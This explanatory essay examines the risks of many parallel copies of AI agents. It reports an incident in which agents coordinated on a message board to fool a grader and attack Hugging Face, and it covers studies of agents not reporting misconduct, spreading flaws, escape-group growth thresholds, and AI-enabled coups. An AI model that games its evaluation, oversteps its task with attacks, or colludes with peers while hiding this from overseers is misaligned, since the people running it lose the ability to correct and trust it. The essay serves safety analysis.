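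The agents wanted to pass their tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the required way, and the agents given those tasks were usually the ones who started looking for another way. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so hundreds of them spent days trying to find out how the grader worked and how to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader.

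Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications closely.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| :- | :- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Useful credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
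| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software in their own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were good at pooling information. The agent that had started the board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more time left. Agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense, possibly because the agents were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

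The agents also divided the work. The newcomer became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. The agents developed rules for claiming a job, pausing it and vetoing a plan, with mixed results. One agent invited objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead when nobody had replied. Others overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. Some then began to sign their messages cryptographically. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender was honest or right.

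The agents bargained very little. The investigators found a few trades, in which one agent offered help in exchange for the same help, but most agents shared what they knew without asking for anything. The investigators noticed no agents that simply took advantage of the others' efforts.

Some agents risked their own success to get information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left and pressured reluctant ones. One agent had promised to take part in an experiment that would probably make it fail, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent argued that the first had nothing left to lose and that the results could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appears to have given in.

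Many agents recognised that the attack was wrong or outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so. Some decided it wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

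The attack faded on 12 July, after a large share of the agents, including all eleven main coordinators, stopped running. The investigators don't know why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### Who joined and who didn't

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not take part in the attack, but few are known to have refused. Wijk and colleagues report only one agent that refused outright, because it judged the activity malicious, and a few others that limited what they did. They also looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of these quickly joined, so at most 53 did not, and most of the 500 must therefore have come from outside this group. Some had probably finished before the attack, and others may have arrived as it was ending or worked only on their own tasks, but the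 investigators give no breakdown.

The 90% figure doesn't show that nine in ten copies of a model would join any attack. The agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and many had been looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible. An agent with a solvable task had less reason to search for the board, and nobody knows what it would have done if it had found it.

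The incident is strong evidence that a large group of agents can form a common project without human direction, but weaker evidence that copies are loyal to each other. The agents had the same problem, and a method that fooled the grader for one would have helped them all, so they had little to gain by defecting, in prisoner's dilemma terms. Even the agents that volunteered to make sacrifices gave up less than it seems. Many of them believed that the grader would reject them anyway, and one with plenty of time left decided that "our own utility maybe already near zero". A harder test of loyalty would be to offer a prize that only one agent could win.

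Training could also explain some of the cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to work with other agents in certain settings, and some may have treated requests on the board as instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, so identical weights were not necessary. However, 21 of the 100 sampled agents mentioned helping others, and some shared discoveries that had no use in their own tasks. A general habit of helping peers could lead copies to act together even when their interests are less well aligned.

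The evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined and could remove confidential details from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis.

### Refusing to take part but not reporting it

Zarov and colleagues tested whether training a model to work in teams would make it more likely to join in wrongdoing. They put groups of Avalon-M1 agents in three simulated situations and ran each situation 30 times with each of ten versions of the model. In the first, the agents could take control away from a committee of humans. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report for a product that might catch fire. In the third, which resembled the Hugging Face incident, other agents urged them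 to join a cyberattack to get credit for a task they couldn't solve.

| Situation | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting at step 200 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Taking control from humans | No agent did it | Every run | At most 7% of runs |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | No runs |

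The agents almost always refused to do harm, but in two situations they largely stopped telling anyone outside the group. The rate at which they reported the doctored safety report fell to between 36% and 38% late in training and then recovered, and the overall change was not statistically significant. The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the takeover test, most considered seizing control and decided against it. In the cyberattack test, agents considered alerting the people in charge of the evaluation in nearly every run until step 200, when the share fell to 70%.

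Zarov and colleagues call this insularity. They suggest it developed because training rewarded the team's results and never reports to outsiders, but their experiments did not test this. For the last three versions, they also changed the model that played the agents urging an attack, but reporting had almost disappeared by then.

These refusals contrast sharply with what happened at OpenAI. Avalon-M1 is a weaker model, and its agents may have realised that they were in a test. They were also openly invited to do wrong, whereas many of OpenAI's agents had spent hours or days cheating in smaller ways before the attack began. The tests therefore don't show that a stronger model would refuse under similar pressure.

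Agents were similarly silent about misconduct in both cases, even though Avalon-M1's agents could contact an inspector, a regulator or an evaluation team. A developer that relies on copies to report each other's misconduct would need to do more than provide a channel. It might have to reward agents during training for using the channel, which Zarov and colleagues plan to try.

### One flaw in every copy

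Hundreds of OpenAI's agents thought the grader would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent days trying to get around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they worked out on the first night.

The 1,200 agents did not correct the mistake. They had read the same research paper about the test, and newcomers learned the same false belief from the board. An agent also stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed.

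Sameness also helps an attacker. Suppose a deceptive message has a 1% chance of fooling any given agent. If a million agents respond independently, it will fool about 10,000 of them. If they all respond alike, there is a 99% chance that it fools none and a 1% chance that it fools them all. The average number fooled is the same, but if the attacker tries 100 different messages, the chance that at least one fools every copy is about 63%. The attacker can also rent an instance of the same model, test messages on it in private, and send only one that works.

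Copies that talk to each other can pass such a message on. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that exchanged images and text in pairs. They showed that one specially altered image placed in a single agent's memory could spread through the population and make the agents behave harmfully. If each affected agent passes the image to one new agent in every round, the number of affected agents doubles each time and exceeds a million after 20 rounds.

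Flaws can also spread through training. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also began to prefer owls, but only when the two models had started from the same or closely matching weights. A developer that trains copies on each other's work could therefore spread a flaw that nobody can see in the data.

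Different contexts give some protection, since a message that fools a copy handling invoices may not fool one that directs ambulances. But a developer can't rely on a second copy to catch the first one's mistakes. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the records. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying and played down their deception. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

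Testing one copy at a time also misses dangers that come from the group. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommended that developers assess what each part of an AI system could do alone, then separately assess what the parts could do by interacting. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that a group of agents may gain abilities that none of its members has. Wijk and colleagues believe this happened on the message board, because some of its experiments needed one agent to give up its own attempt while others stayed to use the result.

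One benefit of identical copies is that a developer can fix a shared fault in all of them. If the developer finds out why one copy fell for a message, it can retrain the model once and replace the weights everywhere. This only works for copies it still controls, and only after someone has noticed the problem.

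## What parallelism adds to an AI's power over people

A developer that loses control of some copies of a model can no longer retrain them or shut them down. To gain power, those copies would need computers to run on, work worth doing, money or positions of authority, and a way to keep people from stopping them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the rest. Having many copies helps with some of these steps but hardly at all with others.

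### From many instances to power

Copying an AI doesn't add computing power. Once the hardware is full, doubling the number of copies roughly halves the computing time each gets, so a group can grow only by earning, borrowing or taking more computing power. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay considers a huge population of AIs that pays for its own hardware, and also a world in which people move cautiously and run few AIs. He thinks the cautious world could be more dangerous in many ways, because a single AI that copied itself would have little competition for server space.

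With enough hardware, extra copies add useful work. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam concludes that more agents solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He adds that he has fewer experiments to go on than he would like. The shrinking gains on harder problems matter less for power than for science, since a group of agents could become rich by doing a vast amount of ordinary work.

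Turning that work into money is harder. A thousand copies selling legal advice might earn a lot, but a hundred million would push the price down, and rival companies would be selling advice from their own copies. The earnings would also belong to whoever owned the copies. Arbel and colleagues expect successful AI-run corporations to accumulate resources, but point out that a human owner has no natural reason to let an AI spend those resources on its own goals. If the business were doing well, though, the owner might rationally let the AIs use some of its assets as they chose, as a kind of salary.

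The power an AI gains from positions of authority depends even less on its number of instances. A company has one chief executive and an electricity grid has a few control rooms, so one well-placed instance could matter more than a million in call centres. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical future in which firms let AIs spend their money, manage other AIs and decide whom to employ, because firms that hold back lose to their competitors. If thousands of firms made the same choice and bought the same model, its copies would hold thousands of these positions without having planned to.

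Having more copies of an AI makes them harder to shut down only if the copies are in different places. Suppose people have a 99% chance of shutting down any one site. If all the copies are at one site, the chance of stopping them all is 99%, whether there are ten or a million. If they are spread over 100 sites, and the shutdown attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

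### When a group can grow by itself

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, worked out when a group of agents that had escaped control would grow and when it would die out. They count an agent only if it is running and can help add others, so a stolen file of weights on an idle computer does not count. New agents can be copies, different models, or AI systems already running that the group recruits.

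Suppose first that every agent tries to add others by itself. The group grows only if each agent adds others faster than it is likely to be lost, whatever the group's size. If losses are faster, a group of ten thousand would shrink at the same percentage rate as a group of ten.

The result changes if the agents work together on each attempt:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

N is the number of agents, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. An attempt lasts τ on average, and p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds. A success adds κ new agents for each existing one. The group loses a fraction μ of its members during each attempt, for example because someone detects them or their computing budget runs out.

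The group grows only when its success rate, p(N), is greater than μ ÷ κ. If a success adds five agents for every ten in the group (κ = 0.5) and the group loses one agent in ten during each attempt (μ = 0.1), it needs a success rate above 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20%.

Crawley and Tanaka assume that larger groups succeed more often, but with diminishing returns. In their main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, and for other sizes:

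p(N) = 1 − 0.9 × (N ÷ 16)^(−0.035)

The exponent, 0.035, measures how much the agents gain from collaboration. It is small, so doubling the number of agents reduces the group's chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The table combines this example with the values of κ and μ above.

| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Expected change in the group per attempt |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 16 | 10% | −5% |
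| 100 | 16% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20% | None |
| 1,000 | 22% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +4.1% |

If a developer tested 16 of these agents, the group would die out, but 1,000 of the same agents would be expected to multiply. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

### How far to trust the threshold

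Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and do not claim that any present group is near a threshold. The figure of 463 depends heavily on the gain from collaboration, for which there is little evidence. OpenAI has published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Fitting the formula to those results gives exponents between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much the agents reasoned. If the rest of the example stays the same, the lowest exponent puts the threshold at about 1,800 agents and the highest puts it at about 90. Three group sizes are too few to show that the formula holds for thousands of agents, and the test did not ask the agents to add anyone to their group.

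Crawley and Tanaka assume that groups of all sizes lose the same fraction of their members in each attempt, which is probably too favourable to large groups. A large group sends more messages and uses more computers, so it is easier to notice. If a group of 10,000 lost 15% of its members during each attempt instead of 10%, it would need a success rate of 30% to avoid shrinking, but its rate is only 28%.

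They also assume that each success brings in new agents in proportion to the size of the group. This makes sense if the agents get into a huge pool of computers that they can all use, but less sense if they get into one small company's servers. If each success instead added 50 agents regardless of the group's size, a group of 20 would grow to about 73, where losses would match additions, and stay near that size. A takeoff therefore requires plenty of unprotected computing power as well as plenty of agents.

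Poor coordination could raise the threshold or remove it. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's variants, the threshold would rise from 463 to about 1,700 if useful work grew more slowly than the number of agents. In another, agents get in each other's way so much that only groups of about 760 to 2,600 grow. The programming and research teams that did worse with 100 members than with 64 suggest that such crowding does happen. But a group that became too large could split into smaller ones, as OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem, so crowding is unlikely to set a firm upper limit.

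The equation also describes an average, which a few lucky groups can raise. A group of 500, for example, succeeds about one time in five. Its most likely result over five attempts is one success and four failures, which would leave it about 8% smaller with the same κ and μ. A group just above the threshold would therefore usually shrink, even though the average over many such groups would rise.

Even so, a safe result with a few agents does not guarantee a safe result with many. Crawley and Tanaka propose **population pacing**, in which a developer gradually enlarges its groups of agents in a controlled environment and measures how their abilities change at each size. The developer would estimate the group size at which agents take off, keep its deployments below it, and repeat the measurements for each new model, because more capable agents would take off in smaller groups. They point out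 that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of only up to 16 agents.

Large tests would be expensive, and a controlled environment can't fully reproduce the defences that agents would face in the real world. But a developer would learn far more from even a rough curve based on tests of 16, 100 and 1,000 agents than from a single test of 16.

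### Defenders can run copies too

People trying to stop a group of hostile copies could use copies too. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued this in *My response to AI 2027*, his reply to a scenario in which superhuman AI leads by 2030 to either utopia or human extinction. He reasoned that if the world's strongest AI could turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could equip buildings with sensors and air filters against a biological attack. He also proposed giving people AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them.

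Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepts that a friendly AI of similar ability could block any particular attack, but doubts that one would exist in time (*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, 2025). He fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a plan they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take longer than that.

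A lead of a few months matters more if growth is faster than exponential. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. For example, if two developers double their number of copies every six months and one is six months behind, the leader always has twice as many. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio widens even when both developers follow the same growth path. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about countries and companies.

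Suppose the leader's number of copies doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path three months behind. The leader starts with 1.25 times as many copies as the rival. It has twice as many after nine months and four times as many after eleven. A shortage of chips or electricity would soon slow this growth, giving the rival time to catch up. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a leader could use a temporary advantage to seize untapped sources of power, and so make its dominance permanent.

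Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month lag seems acceptable, because taking over and building physical defences would both take years. Who is right depends on whether a conflict would be decided by software or by physical production. Six months could be decisive in a contest over software, but an attacker that needed robots and factories would have to wait for them, just as the defenders would have to wait for air filters.

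Kokotajlo also thinks that attack generally beats defence where AI is concerned, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. An attacker does get to choose the target. If a company has 1,000 systems and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one is vulnerable, and many copies of an AI could find it quickly. But the company could also use copies to check its systems. If they found and fixed nine out of ten flaws, the chance that at least one system is vulnerable would fall to less than 10%, provided the defenders acted first and the repairs reached every machine.

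Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that defenders will prepare in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before chatbots started causing it. This is a reasonable warning about priorities, but one example can't settle the matter, and there are counterexamples. Email providers have kept most spam out of inboxes for years.

### Whether the defenders' copies would be loyal

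Extra copies of an AI would not help the defenders if those copies sided with the attackers. Karnofsky makes this argument in Cold Takes, in reply to the idea that many companies and governments would balance each other's power. If their AIs had goals that differed from people's and were willing to cooperate with each other, he argues, the outcome would depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans.

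The AI researcher Abram Demski made a similar objection in the discussion of Buterin's essay. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the best AIs have formed a coalition, and people would depend on them to design the defences. The AIs could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a bad one. Hundreds of AI companies instead of a handful might not solve this, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

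Davidson suggested that a company could test whether its AI was holding back by asking it for the 50 most promising lines of defensive research and asking human experts for their own 50. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to. Kokotajlo answered that employees would struggle to tell a disloyal AI from one that merely had different priorities, so the few who became suspicious would not persuade the rest. The test would also work badly on any subject the AI knew much better than the experts did.

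An alliance between AIs is not certain either. Another participant pointed out that if three hostile AIs shared the world, one might prefer to help humanity defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of humanity's future resources. Others replied that people could neither enforce such a deal nor credibly promise so much. The evidence so far on cooperation between different models is limited but not reassuring. Copies of two different models joined the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI built both.

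### Switching the copies off

People can cut off an AI's electricity, an advantage they would not have over a human army. Hardware for millions of instances fills large data centres, whose owners and power suppliers know where they are. Cold Takes concedes that if everyone realised AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could greatly reduce the number of AIs by attacking or shutting down the few areas with most of the servers.

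Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run. They might persuade, pay or threaten people to rent property and servers for them, or trick a company into believing its AIs were still doing its work. Once the AIs at such a site had enough weapons or human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. He calls all of this speculative.

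How much a hidden site could achieve depends on how much computing power each copy needs. A thousand H100 chips use about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, which an ordinary-looking business could use without attracting much attention. At full efficiency, the chips could run 10,000 copies if each needed as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, but only about 30 if each needed as much as *GATE* estimates for the hardest tasks. Thirty copies working around the clock at expert level could not match a civilisation, but they could still be dangerous, particularly if their plan needed little physical work.

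Governments could make hidden sites harder to set up by tracking chips. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that finding out where chips are and whether they are on should be relatively easy. Telling what they are computing would take more research, and still more to do it without exposing each country's secrets. He thinks it would be enough for a government to find a very large majority of the chips.

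An off switch also helps only if someone decides to use it. OpenAI's staff saw an alert about the agents' message board two weeks before the Hugging Face attack and let the test continue. That decision gets harder as people come to depend on an AI. Hendrycks expects some AIs to become so involved in power grids, finance and people's personal lives that switching them off would do serious damage. A hospital might keep running a model it distrusted because it no longer had enough staff to treat patients without it.

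Dependence of this kind could build up without any hostile plan. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes three ways people could gradually lose influence over decisions. Organisations might automate decisions that people now make, or let AIs join the groups that make them. The third way, which he calls agenda control, is less visible because people still make the final choice, but an AI determines which options they see.

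Suppose 200 cities each ask an AI to narrow forty flood-protection plans down to three. Every council still votes, but if all the cities use copies of one model, and it tends to rule out a certain kind of plan, that kind might never reach any council. This could happen even if the copies didn't communicate or have any goal. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people overrule an AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one AI handles.

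People can depend on AI without depending on one model. A city that can switch to another company's model can turn off one it distrusts and still keep its services running. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that delegation does not permanently disempower people while they can still change the arrangement. Keeping that ability means paying for spare staff or a second supplier that the organisation seldom needs.

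### When the copies obey

Copies that never disobey would create a different danger. Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people can leak plans, work slowly or refuse. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

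AI could remove this check wherever it replaced people. Copies could read a whole country's messages or argue with its voters individually, and the ruler would need only enough hardware and control of the model's instructions. The ruler would also no longer have to persuade thousands of people who could each refuse, because if one copy carries out an order, other copies with similar instructions probably will too. This similarity could also protect people, because if a developer reliably trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse them.

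Kokotajlo made a broader version of this argument in his interview with Rodriguez. Training the best models requires huge data centres, so he expects only one to five companies to have them. If each company ran one to three leading models in a million copies each, and the models were superintelligent, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. Their values would determine what armies of robots did and what people read on their phones. He says nobody can choose those values at present, because nobody knows how to specify them reliably. If researchers solved that problem, the companies' chief executives might make the choice, and between one and 100 people could reshape the world.

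Counting each model as one mind probably exaggerates how united its copies would be, since they would work for millions of users with conflicting aims. The argument is more convincing about what the copies share, such as a political bias or a company instruction that overrides the user's. Someone who controlled these shared traits or instructions could influence millions of conversations without directing them individually.

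The number of models could also be larger. Governments could break up or regulate the leading companies, and anyone with suitable hardware can run models with published weights. Kokotajlo thinks a world with millions of small AI projects would need international coordination, because larger training runs produce better models.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have studied how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They describe three main dangers:

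- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or company replaces staff with AIs that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains a model to serve them covertly, and other organisations then put it to work without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have the use of a far better model than anyone else, for example to plan strategy or design weapons.

Being able to run many copies of an AI matters most when the AI is openly loyal to a leader, because a leader who wants to do without thousands of officials needs thousands of replacements. It also helps someone who wants to make a model secretly loyal, since a single act of tampering would affect every copy.

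Seizing a country takes physical force, and there are still far too few capable robots to supply it, so a would-be dictator would need soldiers and police. Kokotajlo expects early projects run by superintelligent AI to employ millions of people, with AIs telling them through their phones which part goes where. Workers like these could strike, but the protection that comes from needing people would weaken as armies automated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of a country's military power, so whoever staged a coup would not have to build weapons if they could take over the software that operated existing ones.

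A leader who used AIs to stage a coup would also take a considerable risk. To keep the plan secret, the leader would have to remove many of the people who might notice the AIs misbehaving, and would then have to trust the AIs to hand over the power they had won. If the AIs had other goals, the coup would give them an opportunity they could not have created themselves.

Arbel and colleagues point out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. These powers could prevent a gradual concentration of wealth, but they would be of little use after a coup suspended elections. Kokotajlo proposes that the public vote on the values that the leading models should have, including rights for everyone and a share of the profits. He argues that this would spread power across the whole population even if only ten models existed. But the vote would bind nobody unless outsiders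 could check that companies had trained their models to hold those values, and developers don't yet know how to check this reliably even for their own models.

Governments could adopt simpler safeguards sooner. They could require several officials from different institutions to approve any change to the instructions of a model used by the army or police, and could keep people in the posts where a refusal would matter most. These measures would slow decisions down, so an army that feared a faster rival would have a strong reason to remove human oversight. Hendrycks expects organisations to remove it for efficiency once nobody has had to correct the AI for months or years.
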